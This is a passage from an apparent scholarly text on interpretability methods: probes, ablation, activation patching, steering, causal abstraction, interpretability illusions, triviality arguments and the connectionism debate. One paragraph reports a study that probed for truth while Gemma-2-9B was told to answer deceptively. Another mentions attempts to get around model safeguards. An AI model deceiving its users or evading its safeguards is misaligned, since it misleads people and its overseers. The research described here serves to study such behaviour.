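A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when copied into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, and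 all 50 of the main probes did better than this control. For the keys, a suitable control would give each subject noun a fixed random label, so that "keys" might always be A and "boys" always B.

### What an intervention has to change

To test the use condition, researchers change the state and check how the output changes. Harding requires the change to reduce the information about one property without affecting information about others. The output must then get worse in the way expected if the model used that property. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 99% and "is" 1%. If it used the subject's number, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A change to 99% "were" and 1% "was" would not be evidence that it used the subject's number, since the model would still be choosing a plural verb.

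An intervention on number can give a false positive if it also damages other information. The vector at "cabinet" might also carry information about which noun is the subject, and losing that would disrupt agreement too. The intervention can give a false negative if later layers read number from a direction it missed. Harding therefore asks researchers to check the change with every plausible probe for number and with probes for other properties. No experiment can check them all, so evidence that a network uses a feature comes in degrees.

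Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. For example, an experiment on verbs alone could show that a state helps a model choose "are", but not whether the same state helps it choose "they" in the next sentence.

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables part of a network. Researchers run the model normally and again with that part disabled, then compare the outputs. A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the part's indirect effect as the measure in the normal run minus the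 measure in the altered run.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes replacing an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, and with its value for a different input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones. Setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they never normally receive, and any damage may come from that. Setting it to its average of 5.5 removes only the difference between singular and plural. But if another neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average of 5 is also a value that later layers never normally receive.

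Ablating a whole component removes all the information it carries, so a fall in the score for "are" shows that the component matters for this sentence, but not that it carries the subject's number.

### Erasing a property

A more precise method removes only what a probe can read. Researchers train a linear probe for number and then subtract from each vector the part that lies along the probe's direction θ:

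h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

In the earlier example of two neurons whose sum tracks number, θ is (1, 1), and removing that direction turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1). Every vector's activations now add up to 0, so the sum no longer carries any information, but the difference between the two activations in this vector is still 2. The researchers then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe can find the property.

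*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT had to prefer "goes" to "go". Probes could read a noun's number almost perfectly in every layer. The hidden verb's position contained no information about number at first, but this information built up over the early and middle layers.

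Erasing grammatical number at the subject noun reduced BERT's accuracy only in the first eight layers, while erasing it at the verb reduced accuracy only after the ninth. The early layers probably pass the number from noun to verb, after which the noun's copy no longer matters. This is better evidence of use than a probe would give, since probes can still detect the noun's number after layer 8.

BERT also encodes the grammatical number of nouns and verbs along different directions. When the researchers erased the verb directions from the noun's representation, accuracy did not fall. Someone who had tried only this would have wrongly concluded that BERT does not use the noun's number.

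The method removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers might still use number in another form. It may also remove properties that usually occur with number. And because the directions it erases are formal properties of the vector, the result doesn't show whether their meaning adds anything to the explanation.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a state with one from another run of the same network. For the keys, it has three steps:

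1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet", the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

If the replaced activation carries the subject's number and later layers use it, "are" should become more likely even though the input now says "key". Researchers often report how much of the original difference the patch restores:

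recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 4/5. In the corrupted run, "is" is about seven times as likely as "are", and the patch reverses those odds.

If information passes through a series of states, patching any one of them can restore most of the output, so a recovery of 4/5 doesn't mean that the activation accounts for four fifths of the output. For example, Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and patched in activations from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the MLP in the first layer raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's answer. Patching the MLP in either of the next two layers also changed the answer, so the recoveries for the three layers cannot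 be shares of a total.

The result also depends on the sentence used for comparison. In *MIB*, a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that this choice largely defines the task. "The key to the cabinet" differs from the clean sentence only in number. If the corrupted run used "The dog near the cabinet" instead, the patch would also carry whatever distinguishes keys from dogs.

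An advantage of patching over setting an activation to zero is that it inserts a value the network produces on a real input. The combination of activations may still be unnatural, because a state from a sentence about several keys is mixed with states from a sentence about one key. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that patching can introduce artifacts.

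### Steering

In steering, researchers push a state along a direction:

h′ = h + αd

For example, d might be the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, and α sets the strength of the push. If researchers steer the vector for "The key to the cabinet" towards the plural, "are" should become more likely. "Have" and "open" should too, if the direction represents grammatical number and doesn't just promote the word "are". A very large α can push the vector outside its normal range, and the output may then be weak evidence of how the model usually works.

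Steering can fail even when a probe succeeds. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether language models treat settled gains and losses differently from those that exist only on paper. The researchers could read this distinction from a model's activations with a linear method, but steering along the corresponding direction did not control the model's behaviour. *COMPASS* (2026) warns that attention heads chosen because they carry readable information may have no effect on the output, or may have the opposite of the intended effect. It instead selects heads by how much they change the scores for the next token.

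### Comparing methods by their effects

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared the causal effects of directions proposed by seven methods for finding features such as grammatical number. They used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task used pairs such as "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are". For each pair, they ran the model on one sentence and replaced its activation's component along the proposed direction with the component from the other sentence, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They then measured how far the odds moved towards the other sentence's verb.

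They repeated this for every layer and at several positions in the sentence, with 400 examples for finding the direction and 100 new ones for testing it. A method's score is the average over layers of its best result in each layer, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. These are the scores for the largest model, averaged over all the tasks:

| Method | How it chooses a direction | Effect | Selectivity |
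|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | Trains it to produce the other sentence's output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Separates the two classes | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Joins the averages of the two classes | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | Joins the centres of two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | Follows the greatest variation in the activations | 1.81 | 1.50 |
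| Linear discriminant analysis | Separates the averages relative to the spread within classes | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | By chance | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effect, but it is also the only method whose training uses the model's outputs. The researchers therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" for one class and "give" for the other, and measured selectivity by subtracting each method's score on this task from its original score. DAS lost most of its lead because it could also find directions that produced the arbitrary words. In all six models with at least 160 million parameters, the linear probe was more selective than DAS. An intervention may change the output as intended through a mechanism that has little to do with how the model normally predicts a verb.

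In the MIB tests, Mueller and colleagues also found that DAS was best at locating a variable from a proposed causal model of a task. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The tests covered arithmetic and multiple-choice questions as well as language, so the advantage of DAS isn't limited to grammar.

### When probes and interventions disagree

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model whether statements were true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

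The researchers then removed features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. However, removing these probe-only features shifted the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did.

One reason is that a feature can match the probe's direction but rarely be active. When the researchers also took activity into account, the 16 features they chose changed 17.6% of the answers. Earlier experiments had shown that the probe's direction affected the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features had that effect. The result comes from one model and one task.

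A state can also control something other than what its label suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined states from which a probe could read a candidate answer while a model was still writing out its reasoning. Replacing such a state with one for a different candidate often changed which candidate the model mentioned next. Replacing it with one from another mention of the same candidate usually made no difference, nor did a random change of the same size. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases with a swap, compared with 0.3% without one. The state seems to have controlled the next mention more than the final answer, although the experiment was exploratory and does not rule out a small effect on the answer.

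### Backup mechanisms and null results

An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that works. In another part of the same study, the researchers tested their steering method by trying to push the model towards a different answer just before it answered. The method changed none of 400 answers, so a null result from it elsewhere would not be evidence of what the model does or doesn't use.

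A network may have more than one route to the same output. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in trained language models with little effect on performance. Lasri and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject in a single layer of BERT had almost no effect on verb agreement. Blocking the verb's direct attention to the subject over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10%, while blocking every word's attention to the subject over layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to 40%. Much of the information about the subject evidently reached the verb through other words.

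In such cases, several routes may be working all the time. A backup mechanism, by contrast, contributes little until another part fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention head A normally adds 4 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", while head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. When a researcher removes A, B adds 3, so the total falls by only 1. B's weights are unchanged, but it responds differently because A's output is missing from the residual stream that B reads.

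Simple ablation would make A look unimportant and B look useless, since removing B alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the total by 4. Removing A while holding B at its normal output also lowers it by 4, and this is closer to the interventionist idea of changing one factor while keeping the others fixed. But both experiments require the researcher to already know about B, and a large model has too many parts to test every combination.

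*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a certain direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote. Removing it sometimes had a strong effect too, but did not erase all the information about which language to use. Other directions must also have carried that information, and the removal alone does not show whether they were already influencing the output or began to do so only after the removal.

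## When an intervention shows that a network computes a given variable

If a patch makes a model choose "are" instead of "is", the patched state matters to the choice. But that state might carry the subject's number, the identity of the subject noun or just a preference for the word "are". Each possibility implies different results for other patches. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when the algorithm correctly predicts the results of such interventions. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test for this by proposing an algorithm, matching its variables to internal states of the network, and swapping those states between runs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

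### Swapping one sum for another

A network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z, might first compute S = x + y and then add z. To test this, researchers choose two inputs, a base and a source, and a place in the network where S might be represented. They run the network on the base input and replace the values at that place with those the source input produces there.

1. Run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the state at the chosen place. If the hypothesis is right, this state carries S = 9.
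2. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace its state at that place with the saved one.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and compare the two outputs.

An interchange intervention is an activation patch that tests whether a state in the network plays the role of a named variable in an algorithm.

A single output of 12 would be weak evidence for S. Each number in this source input is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base input, so a state that carried y + z or x + z would also give 12. A different source input separates the hypotheses:

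| What the state carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 7 |
| x + z | 12 | 10 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every ordered pair of inputs, of which there are a million here. They also require a location for z that passes the same test.

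The last row of the table can occur even when a probe succeeds. Geiger and colleagues describe an adding network with three internal states, which hold x + y, z and x + y + z. Only the state with the full total feeds the output. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first state, but swapping that state leaves the output at 6.

The method also bears on whether a network has symbols of its own. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) both have S = 9, so a network that computes S must respond the same way to the states they produce, even if the numbers in those states differ. A shared response of this kind would make two states count as the same symbol.

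Real networks rarely match all of an algorithm's predictions, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. A score of 100% means that the algorithm describes the network correctly under the swaps tried. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline. Chance alone can give 50% if there are only two possible answers, and swapping a state that the network doesn't use leaves the output unchanged, which counts as agreement whenever the algorithm predicts no change.

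### A test on natural-language inference

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They used artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm produced the correct labels by comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The training set contained only the minimum a simple symbolic program would need to solve the test.

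A version of BERT trained on this task got 88.5% of the test right. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%, and BERT without its earlier training on ordinary text got about 49%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT had succeeded by learning something like the labelling algorithm.

The researchers tested 13 of the algorithm's intermediate variables one at a time, searching dozens of places in the network for each. One variable was the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". They took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tried all million ordered swaps between them. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the label the algorithm predicted and at least one swap changed the network's label, rather than calculating an average accuracy.

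The variable for the relation between the objects had the largest set, with 383 examples in BERT's fourth layer. The LSTM's largest set for this variable had 7. BERT's sets for the other twelve variables had between 55 and 214 examples, and none of the LSTM's had more than 25.

The contrast between the networks is good evidence that BERT had learned part of the algorithm, but the evidence about exactly which variable it computes is weaker. The researchers tried variables that covered slightly more or fewer words. All of them did worse, but one that included the first sentence's subject noun still reached 372. The algorithm also leaves out much of what BERT does, since BERT had labelled the other 617 examples correctly too.

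### Learning which direction to swap

The 2021 experiments replaced whole vectors. This is too crude if a vector carries S together with other information, because the swap moves everything at once. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction, or several, that carries only the variable. For a direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations encodes S, and their difference encodes something else. The base input produces (2, 1), so S is 3, and the source input produces (4, 5), so S is 9. Along the direction in which both neurons increase equally, we replace the base run's component with the source run's, which gives (5, 4). The sum is now 9, but the difference is still 1, as in the base run.

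To find v, a program starts with an arbitrary direction and performs many swaps. It compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjusts v to reduce the errors, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues described a success with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs show the same relation, which means that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Some researchers had argued that only a system with symbols could do this in a general way. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. No grouping of individual neurons fitted the algorithm, but rotating the space of activations revealed directions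 that did. So the network's variables were spread across many neurons, as Smolensky expected, but later processing used them much as a symbolic program would.

### Dormant pathways

A search that rewards the right output may find a direction that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

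y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Unit 1 carries x but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but its activation is 0 for every input. Only unit 3 passes x to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping unit 3 turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Swapping along an equal mixture of units 1 and 2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because unit 1 differs between the two inputs and unit 2 affects the output. Swapping either unit alone would leave the output at 1. The mixed direction passes the interchange test for every pair of inputs, although the network normally copies the number through unit 3.

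Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model can usually supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 plays almost no part. They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

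| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name (%) | Answers switched to the other name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP state | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

A fall of 100% means the model's output no longer favors either name on average, and a larger fall means it favors the wrong one. Swapping one direction in the MLP had far more effect than swapping the whole MLP state, and most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel. They recommend this removal as a check for an illusion, and the direction in the residual stream passed it.

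Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check can reject a genuine direction. They apply it to unit 3 of the tiny network. The part of the unit's direction that is connected to the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave this part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which gives 5 for both unit 3 and the illusory mixture. The network has only one connected direction because its output is a single number, so we cannot tell from it whether the check works in larger models.

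Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the results for GPT-2. They got almost the same numbers, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, but they regard 4% as a failure to find the variable, not as an illusion of having found it. The preference for the correct name can fall by about half without changing the answer, for example if the name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the fall in preference in their original paper, arguing that a model may add up the contributions of several components, so a component is still important if intervening on it removes half the preference.

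The two groups also disagree about a task in which GPT-2 XL recalled facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may work for no other pair, and that it tests only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer". They are right to ask for separate training and test examples, but this safeguard would not catch the mixed direction in the tiny network, because that direction works for every number.

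### States that the network never produces

Unit 2 has an activation of 2 after the mixed swap, although it is 0 for every real input. Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the variation that inputs cause is true of each value a swap copies, but not always of the resulting combination. Even the genuine swap of unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, because units 1 and 3 are normally equal.

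An unnatural state is therefore not enough to show that a direction is illusory. The concern is whether the swap pushes some part of the state outside its normal range and so gives that part an effect it does not usually have. The answer can depend on how the state is divided into parts. Makelov and colleagues show that, after a rotation of the tiny network's hidden layer, the mixed direction takes over the role of unit 3. They argue that the direction in GPT-2 can't be defended this way, because a similar rotation there would have to combine separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

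### Aligning any algorithm with almost any network

Redescribing a system can also create variables that nothing in it computes. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues gave the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part computes whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part checks the second pair separately, but the final answer and whether the first pair matches together determine whether the second pair does. If that derived fact is treated as a variable, the circuit can be described as checking each pair and comparing the results. Changing one of the variables in this description requires replacing the function that one of the circuit's parts computes, not just that part's current value.

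Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. They allow any reversible map from a network's states to new variables, including maps that bend and fold the space. Given such freedom, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
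2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Because each input leaves a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect encode a lookup table from each input's state to the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it can output a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

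The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the two-pair task, complicated maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the task about names, they reached 100% on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complicated maps were nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete.

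Accuracy for one algorithm for the two-pair task stayed at about 50%, even with complicated maps. Accuracy on the task about names was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. So a perfect map may exist but be impossible to find from a limited set of examples.

### The philosophical triviality argument

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem for physical objects, arguing that almost any physical system implements any computation. For example, one could list the states a rock passes through in a minute next to the steps of a program, and declare that each state stands for the step beside it, so that the rock counts as running the program.

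Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has a separate part for each part of the computation, and these parts affect one another as the computation specifies, even in situations that do not arise. A matching sequence of states is not enough, so the rock is ruled out, much as Block's requirement that an interpretation fit every possible sum rules out Searle's wall.

Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' result as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because this reply does not refute it. The alignments have separate variables and correctly predict the results of swaps. The result is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Nobody could use it to show that an adding network plays chess, whereas Putnam's argument has no such restriction. The trouble in both arguments arises because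 someone can choose the mapping after seeing what it has to achieve.

Researchers have an advantage over philosophers here, because they can measure how complicated a mapping is and test it on new inputs. But these checks don't resolve every ambiguity. Shagrir's three-level device, for example, is both an AND gate and an OR gate under mappings that are equally simple and hold for every input.

### Remedies proposed in 2025 and 2026

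The most direct remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to think that a network encodes the variable linearly. The accuracy of linear maps rises slowly during training, which suggests that they depend more on what the network has learned than non-linear maps do. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, and some networks encode variables non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

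They propose instead to test whether the alignment predicts behaviour on new cases. In their minimal sense of implementation, a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some translation, but few of these algorithms explain much. Someone who thinks a child uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and faces should expect the child to manage arrows as well. They cite a study of a language model in which finding the variables for a price comparison helped predict whether the model would succeed with unfamiliar currencies. Complicated maps failed on new names, which suggests that this test can expose a contrived alignment.

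Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which rival explanations would fit the same results. If changing a model's internal state makes it refuse requests, the experiment is evidence that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the state is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect would persist against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Reporting these details shows how many explanations remain, but doesn't establish which one is correct.

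It may also be possible to compare algorithms without naming them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it. They change parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a second network's states resemble those of the variants as closely as the first network's do. In a test on six known algorithms for recognising whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, the average score was 0.43 among the four based on sorting, and 0.01 between these and the two based on counting. On the task about names, it was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. The method measures resemblance by linear maps, so it relies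 on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

### Syntax as wiring and semantics as function

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest choosing the explanation that has the shortest description while being faithful to the network. They reorganise the network into simpler parts that together compute the same function, then try to explain each part, instead of starting with an algorithm and searching for a match. In their illustration, a tangled diagram of a network that classifies animals and their colours becomes two separate mechanisms, one for animals and one for colours. They acknowledge that a compact description can still be hard for people to understand, for instance if it uses complicated non-linear parts.

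They express this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, and they give "syntax" and "semantics" special meanings. A network's syntax is its wiring diagram, with boxes for the parts and lines for what passes between them. Its semantics is the set of functions the boxes compute. If a box multiplies a vector by a table of learned weights, that multiplication is the box's semantics.

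Semantics in this sense is different from content. A network with random weights has semantics because its parts compute functions, even if none of its states are about anything. In the adder, the semantics of the AND gate could be the rule that maps two input voltages to an output voltage. That rule stays the same whether 4 volts stands for one or for zero.

Wiring also differs from the form of a vehicle, since two voltages on the same wire differ in form but have the same diagram. In the terms of Gauderis and colleagues, the question of what a state is about comes closest to a further step, in which an interpreter assigns human concepts to the parts. Reorganising the wiring can make that step easier, as it does with the animals and their colours, but the diagram and its functions can be complete before anyone assigns those concepts.

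## The systematicity argument and the causal role of parts

A machine can get from "P and Q" to "P" by a copying rule because the first sentence contains the second as a part. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues that human thought depends on parts like this, and that a neural network has none unless it implements the kind of symbol system found in an ordinary computer. Much of the later debate is about parts that could be recovered from a network's activations without being physically present in them, and whether such parts could have effects.

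### Nodes and constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. One is a network with separate nodes for "P and Q", "P" and "Q". When the node for "P and Q" becomes active, it activates the node for "P". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes down whatever is in the place of "P". Both machines make the same inference, but the expression on the tape contains "P", whereas the node for "P and Q" only activates another node. A labelled diagram of the network can hide this difference, because the label "P and Q" has parts even though the node does not, and the labels have no effect on what the network does.

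Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, which are parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the constituents mean and how they are arranged. Second, its processes respond to this structure, so that a single operation can take "P and Q" to "P" however complicated P and Q are. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the mind is classical in this sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally, and expect symbols in the brain to have physical counterparts whose arrangement causes behaviour.

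A distributed pattern does not have constituents just because it covers many units. The units are parts of the pattern, but they need not represent parts of what the pattern represents.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

One traditional argument for constituents is that thought and language are productive, meaning there is no limit in principle to the number of sentences a person can understand. "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" could go on indefinitely and remain easy to follow. A finite mind could do this by building long representations out of short ones. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland replied that people soon get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory and attention, and point out that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. But their case does not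 depend on this unlimited ability, which nobody ever fully exercises.

Fodor and Pylyshyn rely instead on systematicity, which concerns ordinary thoughts. Any native speaker of English who can say that Ann admires Bob can also say that Bob admires Ann. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because each phrase can be learned without the other. Vocabulary is like a phrase book in this respect, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that animals' minds are systematic too. They would bet that an animal able to learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

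Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Anyone who can think that Ann admires Bob can also think that Bob admires Ann, and this is not an accident.
2. Having a thought involves having an internal representation of what one thinks.
3. The only good explanation of the link is that the two representations have the same constituents in different arrangements, with each constituent meaning the same thing in both.
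4. So mental representations have constituents.
5. The nodes of a connectionist network have causal connections to one another, but no constituents.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which its states represent things.

Most connectionists accept the second step. The third step includes compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Idioms show why this is necessary, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

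Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a classical system, just as an electronic circuit can run a program. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates and defends the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organised, but if it explains it by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language of thought hypothesis.

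### From single nodes to patterns

The network in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example has one unit for each thought. They add in a footnote that "nothing relevant to this discussion is changed" if each node is a pattern over several units. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument would then show that no network can have compositional representations, though everyone agrees that networks that implement classical systems have them. He finds the mistake in the step from single units to patterns. Unlike a unit for Ann, which stays in one place, a distributed representation of Ann can change with the role she plays.

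Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, explains the gap more precisely. If each thought had its own group of units, a network could have the units for one thought and lack those for another. But two thoughts may be different patterns over the same units. A network that can represent one then already has the units for the other, and only its ability to produce both patterns needs explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not show that connectionists cannot explain this ability. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, similarly object that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks.

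Lormand nevertheless defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, and suggests that Smolensky's pattern for a cup with coffee just means that hot liquid, a burnt smell and the other features are all present. A classical system would express this by joining several symbols with "and", so on this interpretation the pattern has constituents. However, a list of features cannot represent who admires whom, because "Ann admires Bob" and "Bob admires Ann" mention the same people and the same relation. To distinguish them, a representation must also bind each person to a role.

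### Tensor products

Suppose a network represents Ann by the vector (1, 0) and Bob by (1, 1). If it represented a sentence by adding these vectors, it would get (2, 1) for both "Ann admired Bob" and "Bob admired Ann". It could instead have one unit for Ann as admirer and another for Ann as the person admired. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that if these two features have nothing in common, the theory does not explain why anyone who can represent one can also represent the other.

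Smolensky's solution, published in 1990, represents roles by vectors too. Let the admirer's role be (1, 0) and the role of the person admired be (1, 1). The network binds a person to a role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The products fill a table with two rows and two columns. For example, Bob in the role of admirer gives a top row of 1 × 1 and 1 × 0, and the bottom row is the same. To represent a sentence, the network adds the tables for its two bindings:

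| What the table represents | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann as admirer | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob as admired | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **"Ann admires Bob" (sum)** | **2, 1** | **1, 1** |
| Bob as admirer | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ann as admired | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **"Bob admires Ann" (sum)** | **2, 1** | **1, 0** |

The four numbers in each table are the activations of four units, and they differ between the two sentences. The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role and longer role vectors.

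Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, who also fit tensor products to the activations of language models, give the general formula as

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

where each f is a filler, such as Ann, each r is a role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. To recover the filler of a role, one multiplies the table by an unbinding vector. This is a vector whose product with that role is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. For the admirer, it is (1, −1), because

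(1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0

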